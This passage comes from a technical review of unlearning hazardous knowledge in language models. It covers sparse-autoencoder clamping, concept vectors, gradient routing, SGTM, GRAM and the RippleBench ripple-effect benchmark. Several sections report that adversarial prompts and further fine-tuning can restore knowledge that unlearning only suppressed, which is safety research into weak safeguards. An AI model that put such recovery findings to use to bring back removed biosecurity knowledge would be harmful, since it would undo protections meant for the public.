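h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

with a fixed dictionary of directions v and strengths f that are never negative. For any one token, most of the strengths are zero. People can often describe what makes a feature active, although the features don't always follow human topics. To clamp feature j to a value −c, the developer adds (−c − fⱼ)vⱼ to the activations while the model is running. With c = 0, this deletes the feature's contribution, and a larger c pushes the activations the opposite way.

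Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, first tested a single feature in Google's small model Gemma 2B. The feature was active on text about evolution, mutation and natural selection, with a maximum strength of about 11. They tested it on a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model normally answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to 0 had no effect. The probability of the correct answer began to fall when the feature was set between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99.

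The model still answered correctly with the feature set to zero, so it must have been able to reach the answer by another route. This suggests that the feature was not a removable part that held this piece of biology. Only a strong push in the wrong direction overrode the other route, and it made the model confidently wrong. A model that lacked the knowledge would more likely have guessed.

Farrell and colleagues could lower biosecurity accuracy in Gemma 2 2B about as far as RMU does by clamping 10 to 50 features at once, but with more damage on unrelated multiple-choice questions. They also tested how much the choice of direction mattered by detecting the biology features as before and then pushing along random features from the dictionary. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B, but just as well in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the features may therefore have served mainly as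 a detector, with any large disturbance being enough to lower accuracy.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made the detector explicit. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), selects a small number of features, typically 10 to 20, whose average squared activation is high on the forget set compared with the retain set. For each new input, it computes the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active. If the share is above a threshold, usually set so that 95% of retain texts fall below it, DSG clamps all the selected features on every token. Otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged.

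They tested Gemma 2 2B on the 522 biosecurity questions that it had answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the answers, so its original score was 100%. Guessing would give 25%. For each method, they report the setting that removed the most while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions.

| Method | Biosecurity (%) | Unrelated MMLU questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
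| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| DSG | 29.6 | 99.3 |

DSG clearly did best here, but the MMLU questions covered only history, geography, computer science and human aging. For the matching cybersecurity test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology, so each test left out the subject most likely to suffer collateral damage. Of the original four subjects, DSG lost accuracy only on human aging, the one closest to biology, and the loss was only a few questions.

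A harder test used a model trained further on the Harry Potter novels, with the novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retain set. DSG lowered the model's score on questions about the forget set from 33.9 to 1.8, and its score on the retain set rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU barely changed either score. DSG's result is good evidence that a few features can separate texts on similar subjects, at least when the texts differ in other ways.

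Muhamed and colleagues also tried choosing features without any forget set. They searched for "Biology" in a public catalogue of feature descriptions, took the 20 best matches and tried several thresholds. The best version still beat RMU. In this experiment, one word was almost enough to specify the target, although training the autoencoder and describing its features had already required a great deal of text.

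DSG arguably doesn't remove anything from the model. It clamps features at run time when it detects a topic, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. *CRISP* (2025) makes this objection to run-time clamping in general and trains the suppression into the weights. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) also uses the features to guide further training. A company that offers its model only through its own servers could still use DSG, since users can't turn it off.

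Results from 2026 suggest that features are better for detecting a concept than for changing it. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied clamping in image generators. When they tried to erase horses, weak settings left the horse in the picture, and strong ones covered the picture with visual artifacts because they produced activations unlike any the model computes on its own. They then kept the autoencoder only as a detector. Wherever it found the unwanted object, they copied in activations from another part of the same image, which gave much cleaner results. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses features to observe the model. At each of three layers, it picks 64 features that respond more to cybersecurity texts than to Wikipedia,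 and compares the space they span with the space spanned by 64 random features.

### Concept vectors in the weights

Activations exist only while the model is running, so permanent removal has to change the weights. One way to find a target there is to look at the MLP in each layer. Its output is a sum

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

in which the vectors v are fixed columns of weights and the multipliers m depend on the text. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top-scoring tokens show which words the vector makes more likely. For one vector in Llama 2, they include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row" and "wand".

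In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) called these concept vectors and built a benchmark from them, ConceptVectors. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each contain 352,256 candidates. Hong and colleagues discarded some with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate the top tokens of the rest, and picked the clearest by hand. They then added random noise to each vector and kept it only if the model's answers about its concept changed while answers about other concepts stayed similar. That left 105 vectors in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo.

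The benchmark compares the vectors before and after unlearning. It also compares the model's answers with those it gave originally, using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that is 1 for identical texts. Hong and colleagues added a method of their own, called Needle, which is told where the concept vector is. It adds noise to that one vector and then applies gradient ascent to nothing else. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

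| Method | Overlap of the vector's top tokens with the original | BLEU, questions about the concept | BLEU, questions about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient difference and NPO greatly changed the model's answers but left the concept vectors almost untouched. MEMIT, a method for editing individual facts that Hong and colleagues used to remove facts, changed the vectors somewhat more. Needle destroyed the vector, but many answers about the concept still resembled the original ones, so other weights must hold some of the knowledge. Needle also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much as answers about the target.

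An unchanged vector doesn't prove that knowledge survives, because small changes in many other weights could have permanently stopped the model from using it. Hong and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the model used ten of the concept vectors when answering questions. The average multiplier was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after gradient difference. A prompt written to get around the unlearning raised it to 3.14, higher than in the original model without such a prompt. Three of the four kinds of prompt had this effect, and the fourth lowered the multiplier. The vectors still worked, and the unlearning had mostly suppressed their use.

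On the same ten concepts, Needle, which destroys the vector, kept BLEU between 0.7 and 0.8 on other concepts and at or below 0.05 on the target at suitable settings, even with the adversarial prompts. Such prompts recovered much more about the target after gradient-based methods that preserved the other answers equally well. In *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a controlled Microsoft Research study, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that good scores on standard tests of forgetting don't show that the information is gone.

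Hong and colleagues limited the benchmark to concepts with a clear vector, and they searched only the MLP layers. Most of their examples are specific things such as Netflix, the Olympic Games and the video game Final Fantasy VII. A few hundred vectors out of some 700,000 passed the tests, which shows that some names have a recognisable counterpart in the weights but gives little reason to expect one for a subject as broad as biology.

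### Does it help to know where knowledge is?

Needle starts with the answer to a question that a developer would normally have to solve. Researchers disagree about whether solving it improves unlearning.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that which components appear to store a fact depends on the method used to find them. Many methods look for the components that most influence the output. But to name an athlete's sport, a model has to look up the fact and then carry it to the position where it predicts the next word, so these methods may well pick out components that only carry the answer. If a developer disables those, the fact stays in the weights, and the model may still retrieve it by another path when the question is worded differently. The paper's hypothesis is that unlearning will be more robust if it changes the components that look up the fact.

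However, Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that successful unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods select, according to *LACUNA* (2026).

This finding is compatible with the results for Needle. Knowledge may have a location that current methods fail to find, or it may be too spread out to have one. The results also depend on how researchers measure success. A developer can stop a model from giving an answer by interfering at almost any point between the stored fact and the output, so a test that measures only answers will show little benefit from intervening at the right location. The benefit should appear when someone tries to restore the knowledge, which is where Needle did best.

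Both sides have lacked an independent record of where the knowledge is stored. *LACUNA* points out that treating one localization method's results as the true location and scoring other methods against them is circular, because it measures only whether the methods agree. Its testbed avoids this by fixing where the knowledge will be stored before the model is trained on the data. It works with individual parameters, whereas an earlier attempt used whole neurons, and it combines the new knowledge with general language training. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes those parameters.

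*LACUNA* can provide strong evidence against a method that fails to find a known location. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works on ordinary models, where nobody confined the knowledge to one place and it may have no comparable boundary. Even if a method finds the exact location, removing the knowledge could damage other knowledge that uses the same parameters, a problem that Wybitul and colleagues study as entanglement.

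### Deletion and suppression in a network people can read

In a large model, researchers have to infer from indirect signs whether knowledge has been removed. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small enough to inspect. Each network learns a logical formula in which each clause represents a concept. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false inputs and four clauses of four inputs each, and the correct output is "true" if all the inputs in at least one clause are true. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer, where a neuron that detects a clause has large positive weights on exactly that clause's inputs. Other neurons prevent false positives.

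A clause can disappear from a network's outputs but remain in its weights. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on each of four inputs and is active when their sum exceeds 3.5. If all four inputs are true, the sum is 4, so the neuron is active. If every weight is then reduced by 15%, the sum falls to 3.4 and the neuron no longer responds. The network now fails every test on that clause, but the neuron still weights the same four inputs in the same proportions.

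Kodama and colleagues compared three ways of removing a clause. The first was gradient ascent. The second was a task vector, for which they trained a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original. The third was distillation, in which a new network starts from random weights and learns to imitate the old one only on examples of the other clauses. They tuned all three so that the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the rest.

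They measured how far the clause's weights had turned from their original direction, where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle. Then they retrained the networks and counted the epochs (rounds of training) until the clause was detected again 80% of the time, with a limit of 60. The table gives the median for successful runs on formulas whose clauses share no inputs.

| Method | Change in direction | Retraining on the removed clause | Retraining only on other clauses |
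|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | 17 epochs | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector left the stored clause almost intact. The clause often came back even when the retraining data contained no example of it, so the network can't have relearned it from that data. When the clauses shared inputs, it came back more often, in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in all runs after the task vector. After distillation, it almost never came back. Even retraining on all the clauses, including the removed one, did not restore it after distillation, though it did after the other two methods.

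The large change of direction under distillation is weaker evidence of deletion than it looks, because a network that starts from random weights will probably use different neurons even for the clauses it keeps. The network's failure to recover the clause from other data is better evidence.

Kodama and colleagues then asked how unrelated data could restore a clause. Random drift might have moved a slightly altered network back across a threshold, or the retraining might have reversed the removal. They split the weight change during retraining into a part along the line of the original removal and a part at right angles to it. After removal with a task vector, nearly all the change lay along that line. After gradient ascent, most of it did, though less consistently. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back along the line from moving further out, but since the clause returned, reversal is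 the natural interpretation. The weights for the other clauses still fitted the original arrangement, and improving them apparently restored the removed clause too.

This suggests that a better test for larger models is to retrain them on unrelated texts. If the removed knowledge came back, that would be much stronger evidence that the weights had held it all along than fast relearning from the forget set alone. When Kodama and colleagues retrained the networks on only the removed clause, the clause returned quickly after all three methods, including distillation, where there was probably nothing left to recover. Fast relearning of this kind therefore can't show whether knowledge was deleted or only suppressed, which makes the partial return of biosecurity knowledge after ELM ambiguous.

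The comparison with large models is limited because a logical clause has an exact definition, the largest formulas had only eight clauses, and nobody can yet read a language model's weights in this way. Distillation is also close to retraining without the forget set. It succeeded by starting again from random weights, which for a large model would lose much of the saving that makes unlearning attractive.

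## Training a network so that a subject can be cut out later

The methods in the last two sections start from a finished model, so they depend on how training arranged its knowledge. A developer who controls the original training can choose that arrangement in advance. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique in which developers label some of the training data, let those data change only one region of the network, and delete that region when training ends. This training is meant to put the subject in a separate part of the network, so the technique doesn't require ordinary training to do so.

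### Controlling which weights a text can change

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which the algorithm computes a gradient for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. Ordinary training then moves every weight a little against its gradient. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the text:

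change in a weight = −(step size) · mask · gradient

A mask of 1 trains the weight on the text as usual, and a mask of 0 stops the text from changing the weight. The mask doesn't change the forward pass, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to train only the other 16. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder to redraw digits from the second half alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it drew nearly the same image every time. Digits are hard to separate because they share strokes. When the researchers trained the network on one group of digits without routing, its 32 numbers could also be used to redraw the other group. Routing can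 therefore separate things that a network would normally store together, although here the researchers also added a penalty on large activations to make the two halves specialize.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They first expand the model by adding randomly initialized neurons to chosen layers, then train it from scratch. On selected tokens in the forget set, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. On all other text, they train the original and new neurons alike. Finally, they ablate (delete) the new neurons and train the model for a few more steps on retain text to repair the damage.

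The ERA experiments used a model with 28 million weights and a collection of simple children's stories. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, about 20% of the data. In some runs, only part of the forget set was labelled and the other tree stories were treated as retain text, as would happen if a developer's classifier missed them.

When all the tree stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data gave the removal that best survived retraining on 64 of them. When only some were labeled, ERA did better than filtering, both before and after retraining. ERA also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as more text was routed.

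Another method in the comparison, DEMix, gives each layer one MLP for forget text and another for retain text, and runs only one of them at a time. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, deleting the forget MLPs made the model better at predicting tree stories. Separate modules alone did not confine knowledge of trees to the forget MLPs, because the retain MLPs had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled tree stories, and had learned about trees from those.

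### Selective Gradient Masking

ERA damages other knowledge partly because ordinary text also trains the neurons the developer will later delete, so the model comes to depend on them. Shilov and colleagues address this in their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every layer, they reserve a few MLP neurons and attention heads (units that move information between tokens) as the removable region. They treat three kinds of training example differently.

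| Example | Forward pass | Backward pass | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network | Gradients outside the region set to zero | Only the region |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Region set to zero | Ordinary | Only the rest of the network |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | Ordinary | Everything |

After training, the region's weights are set to zero. The model is prepared for this because it has already learned, from the confidently labelled retain examples, to handle such text without the region. Most of the data is in the unlabelled group, which in the Wikipedia experiment contained a random 90% of the articles outside biology.

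SGTM also masks gradients in a different place from Cloud and colleagues' method, which blocks them at the activations of certain layers. Blocking them there distorts what earlier layers learn and still lets forget text change the weights that carry a neuron's output back into the network. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then zeroes the ones for the protected weights. When Shilov and colleagues tried the older method on Wikipedia, it finished training at about the level a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

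In a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. In each layer, the region to be deleted consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish, 20% of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The ratio of those 965,000 tokens to the 144 million unlabelled ones, which they call leakage, was about 0.7%. Filtering would have a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns from all the Spanish that the filter misses.

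Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though even the largest model was tiny. The first million tokens of a language probably teach a model much more than the next million, so a model with 0.7% leakage can keep well over 0.7% of its ability in Spanish.

### Routing absorption

Very little Spanish leaked, even though training on the unlabelled stories could change every weight. Parameters trained on a few labelled examples also take up related knowledge from unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues had seen this in ERA and named it absorption. This reference calls it routing absorption, to distinguish it from feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. (*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) uses the phrase for a model's adaptation to random gates in its attention layers.)

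The narrowest label was a single token. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California" with a leading space, they blocked the gradients for all but one dimension of the vectors that layers 6 to 18 pass along, so everything the model learned from predicting that token had to go through that dimension. They then looked for the tokens whose output vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, pointed most nearly along the dimension. "California" came first, followed by two variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona, Sacramento and "Los". Only the first of these tokens had been routed. Adding a constant to the dimension's value made the model write about California.

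The ranking is weaker evidence of absorption than it first seems. Words with similar uses tend to have similar output vectors in any language model, so a dimension that matches "California" would probably match "Oregon" too, even if the model's knowledge of Oregon is stored elsewhere. The researchers steered the model with this dimension, but that doesn't show what deleting it would remove.

They did delete the region in a second experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "COVID", "vaccine", "cell" and "tumor", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows the loss on biomedical papers from WMDP's biosecurity forget set and on general educational web text, with the increase over the original loss in brackets.

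| Text | Before deletion | Straight after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Discussions of gradient routing often quote increases in loss of 0.182 on the biology papers and 0.032 on general text. These were measured after the deletion and two further rounds of training. The researchers trained the model on general text for 32 steps, then retrained it on two of the biology papers for 20 steps and took the step with the lowest loss on other papers from the set. Perplexity rose from about 13.4 to 16.1 on the biology papers and from 18.6 to 19.2 on general text. The deletion alone had harmed performance on general text more than on virology.

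The middle row supports absorption, since the model also got worse at predicting words that the researchers had not routed. But the comparison with general text is uneven, because the model had 32 steps on varied web pages to recover its general ability and only 20 steps on two papers to recover its virology. This difference may explain some of the gap between 0.182 and 0.032.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the region

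Cloud and colleagues' proposed explanation is that training on the labelled examples builds features in the region that are useful for a broader subject. The region also takes part in the forward pass on unlabelled text, so these features would already help to predict that text. The remaining error would then be small, and training would do little to make other parts of the network learn the same thing.

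A model with two weights shows how this could work. It predicts a + b, the right answer is 1, and each example moves the weights in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. The removable region is a. Labelled examples change only a, while unlabelled ones change both weights. If all the labelled examples come first, they bring a to 1. The unlabelled examples then produce no error, b stays at 0, and deleting a removes everything. If the two kinds are mixed equally, b moves half as fast as a and ends at 1/3. With filtering, only the unlabelled examples remain, so b alone must supply the answer and ends at 1.

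The same toy model is also consistent with DEMix's failure. If a isn't used in predictions on unlabelled examples, it can't reduce the error on them, so b again learns the whole answer.

But absorption isn't automatic. If nine general weights replace b, mixed training leaves them together holding 0.82 of the answer. A real network has far more weights outside the region than inside it, so to absorb the subject, the region must have some other advantage, such as learning the subject earlier or already containing features that further training can build on.

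Shilov and colleagues looked for such an advantage in a version of the bilingual model trained with perfect labels. They gave it new stories without any masks and measured how strongly each story would change each part of the network, relative to the size of its weights. Spanish stories would mostly change the region and English stories would mostly change the general weights, as the explanation predicts. But Spanish stories would change the general weights almost as much as English ones would, which is hard to reconcile with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. In 2026, researchers working on a related method still listed the explanation as not directly tested.

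### When related knowledge goes too

Through absorption, the removable region takes in knowledge beyond what was labeled. This helps when the labels missed knowledge that belongs to the target, but the process doesn't check whether the extra knowledge belongs there. A feature that detects infection can help predict the text of both a paper on bioweapons and a leaflet on hand-washing, so the network may come to rely on the region for both.

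In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM sent the articles labelled biology to the region, while the weak filter left out the same articles and the strict filter left out the neighbouring topics too. Shilov and colleagues report each model's loss as a compute penalty, the percentage less training computation an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
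|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general topics because they used the same amount of computation on fewer subjects. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it also hurt performance in neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did, even though the SGTM model had trained on all the articles in those subjects. Its slower learning in general accounts for some of this, and absorption may well account for the rest.

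Shilov and colleagues consider the result a success because they think the SGTM model kept the part of medicine and chemistry that isn't biology, which the strictly filtered model lost, and learned less of the biology in those articles than the weakly filtered model did. That may be right, but the loss on a whole article can't confirm it. If a model gets worse at predicting an article on penicillin, it may have lost knowledge of the bacterial cell wall, the usual dose, or both. With either filter, the developer at least knows which articles the model was not trained on. With SGTM, the final boundary depends on both the labels and the features the region happened to learn from them.

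The region's small size also limits the full model, which developers might want to offer to trusted biologists while giving everyone else the reduced one. With strict masking, only the region could learn from the labelled articles, so even the full model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the region and let biology articles change some of the shared weights. The full model's penalty fell to 30%. Deleting the region raised it to 88%, so less of the biology was removed than with strict masking.

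### Routing or filtering

Filtering the training data is the older and simpler option. O'Brien and colleagues used it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and according to Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, the capability they removed is hard to restore. A filtered model can still learn the subject from enough new training data, and a user can put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness to information in the prompt.

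People have disputed whether routing is better than filtering the training data. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that it is, for three reasons. First, a capable model trained on filtered data will still learn dangerous facts from mislabelled text if they help it predict that text, whereas a routed model can use the copy in the region and needn't store another. Second, a developer who wanted to control access to four dangerous subjects separately would have to train 16 filtered models to cover every combination, but could train one routed model and delete different regions from it. Third, developers could monitor when the model uses a region, which is impossible if the knowledge is absent or spread out. The post adds that the region has to be large enough, or the model will store some of the knowledge elsewhere. It also presents the 0.182 and 0.032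 from the virology experiment as if they were the rises immediately after deletion, which makes the deletion look more selective than it was.

Sanderson replies that leading developers care a great deal about performance, and that routing slightly harmed general performance in a very small model, while filtering did not. For models whose weights are public, the virology result seems to him much weaker than that of *Deep Ignorance*, and he knew of no test of how well routed models resist relearning. He argues that more complete labels would narrow the gap between routing and filtering, but that developers with complete labels would choose by performance and so would probably choose filtering. He sees routing's main advantage in the many cases where nobody can label the data well enough to filter it.

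In another reply to the post, a commenter worried that gradients passing back through the region also reach earlier layers, which could then learn the dangerous material. The commenter put the chance of a significant leak at about 63%. SGTM blocks this path for labelled text but not for unlabelled text.

Shilov and colleagues tested how quickly their Wikipedia models relearned biology by retraining them on an equal mix of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after SGTM, 350 after strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering and only 50 after RMU. The SGTM model was slow partly because its general ability was weaker. In a second test, the researchers started the filtered models from earlier checkpoints that were no better than the SGTM model on general topics, and the SGTM model recovered biology about as slowly as the weakly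 filtered one. The SGTM model's loss fell faster at the beginning, which suggests that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

Their results support what Sanderson says about drawbacks. SGTM's penalty on general topics is small (the paper gives both 5% and 6%), but filtering has none, and the penalty on neighbouring subjects is much larger.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the role of labels. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small MLP for each sensitive subject alongside the main MLP in every layer. Text labelled as virology activates the main MLP and the virology module. This text always trains the virology module, and in the main experiment it also trains the shared weights about half the time. Unlabelled text activates and trains the shared weights and all the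 modules.

Researchers tested GRAM on models with 800 million weights, trained on web text, code and scientific papers, plus four sensitive subjects that together added only 1% to the data: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering in what it kept and what it removed. GRAM needed one training run, while filtering needed five to produce one model with none of the subjects and four models with one subject each.

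With labels on only half the data, GRAM overtook filtering at removing subjects. Roland and colleagues measure performance by the share of an ordinary model's training computation that would give the same loss, so a lower score on a removed subject is better. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM's score is still far from zero, partly because general text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict any scientific paper.

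They also trained models of up to 5 billion weights, with complete labels. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed more of the target subjects as the models grew. This is encouraging for larger models, although there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. Nobody has tested how later stages such as instruction tuning affect the separation. Roland and colleagues warn that when a target overlaps heavily with wanted knowledge, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly with any method.

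These experiments favor filtering when the labels are nearly complete and the developer needs only one version of the model. Routing looks better when many examples lack labels or different users need different versions. Labels for a subject like hazardous biology will probably be incomplete.

### Models that are already trained

All these methods require training from scratch, and few developers would retrain a model for one subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to move knowledge within a model that has already been trained. The method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token.

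REX finds the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text, and adds copies of them. It also scales down the originals to weaken the knowledge they contain. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts, while extra loss terms train the router to separate the two kinds of text. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts gets no more training and is meant to fade. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU, because the remaining weights still contain some of the hazardous knowledge.

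With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. After later fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, but from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. REX has an advantage in this comparison because the developer puts the copies back for the later training, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge again, and deletes them afterwards. It wouldn't have this advantage if an outsider fine-tuned the public model, which doesn't include the copies.

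While REX is moving the knowledge, general text also bypasses the copies. A hazardous passage mislabelled as general therefore trains the original experts, much as unlabelled stories did in DEMix. REX probably depends more on good labels than SGTM does.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also starts from trained models, with up to 32 billion weights, and routes new learning into small added modules while the original weights stay frozen. The method suits behaviours that the model picks up during this training, but it can't remove a subject that the original weights already contain.

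### Letting an algorithm draw the groups

In all these methods, people choose the subject, even if a classifier applies their choice to the documents. *Learn to be Unlearned* (ICLR 2026) presents clustered gradient routing, in which an algorithm instead sorts the training texts into clusters by meaning. The method divides the model's weights into separate blocks, and a small router learns which block should get the main update from each cluster. The forward pass still uses the whole network.

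When someone later asks for a text to be removed, the developer freezes the router, finds the block that holds information on that text and applies an existing unlearning method to that block only. On the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, this preserved more of the model's other abilities than existing methods did, with similar forgetting and privacy risk.

The developer therefore doesn't need to know during training what people will want removed. However, the method is for individual training texts, so its clusters don't have to match human categories. A mismatch would cause problems when removing a whole subject. Papers on virology might share a cluster with papers on vaccines, or be divided between one cluster on genetics and another on epidemics. The developer would then have to change a block that also holds knowledge worth keeping, or change several blocks.

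## How far a removal reaches beyond its target

Removing a concept can also damage a model's knowledge of other subjects. An early version of RMU removed knowledge of introductory virology along with knowledge of bioweapons, and SGTM made a model worse at medicine and chemistry. Most evaluations test only the target and a broad sample of everything else, but researchers have recently begun to measure the damage to subjects related to the target.

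### From ripple effects to ripple curves

The term "ripple effect" comes from knowledge editing, in which a developer changes a single fact in a trained model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the further changes that an edit should cause. If a developer edits a model so that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, tests this on 5,000 edits according to the abstract, but 4,000 according to the paper's own breakdown. Its questions check whether the model made these further changes and whether nearby facts stayed the same. For example, after an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still name the same mother for him.

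Editing methods did badly on this test, with average accuracies between 38% and 66%, even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. In samples of the failures, at least 68% of the responses differed from the old answer but were still wrong. The questions in RippleEdits reach at most two steps from the edited fact, so they don't test whether changing the capital of France also changes the model's answer about the population of Poland.

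In unlearning, the spread is usually unwanted. One exception is in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, where a model that unlearns some harmful knowledge also loses other harmful knowledge that the unlearning didn't target. Similarly, in work on editing, *ChainEdit* (2025) separates the changes an edit should cause from its side effects. Rinberg and colleagues use "ripple effect" for any unintended change in related knowledge, whether or not it is logically connected to the target.

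They plot this change as a ripple curve. Let c be the removed concept, and let A(c′) and A′(c′) be the accuracy of the original and the treated model on questions about another concept c′. Then

ripple(x) = average of [A(c′) − A′(c′)] over all concepts c′ at distance x from c

If the original model correctly answers 80% of the questions at some distance from the target and the treated model answers 65%, the curve's value at that distance is the difference, 15 points. Most people would want a high value close to the target and a value near zero far away. How fast the curve should fall in between depends on what the developer is trying to remove.

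### How RippleBench measures distance

Rinberg and colleagues started from the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the topic each question tests, which gave 584 seed topics. For each seed topic, they found the 1,000 closest articles in English Wikipedia by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961 different questions.

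Distance is either the similarity between two embeddings or an article's rank in the search results. For the influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include one on the H3N2 strain. Rhinovirus appears between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Articles beyond rank 500 include lists of films and one on the database program Berkeley DB. The ranking can be wrong when a name has several meanings. For example, the closest article to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of that name.

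To check the benchmark, Rinberg and colleagues collected more than 5,200 responses from 61 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. When one of two articles was among the ten closest to a topic and the other was far down the list, workers picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both articles were far away, workers did no better than chance. The ranks can therefore be used to compare broad bands of distance, but not to compare rank 300 with rank 400.

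Workers answered 71% to 76% of the questions correctly when they could see the extracted facts, and 46% to 48% when they couldn't. The gap was about the same at every distance from the target, so a drop near the target is unlikely to be caused by worse questions there. However, workers saw only questions that a language model had rated easy, or questions from a parallel set on school subjects, so the study provides less evidence about the specialist questions.

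### The curves of eight methods

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight removal methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using treated models that Che and colleagues released in 2025. The original model is accurate at every distance from the target. All eight treated models lose the most accuracy near the target, and nearly all recover as the distance grows.

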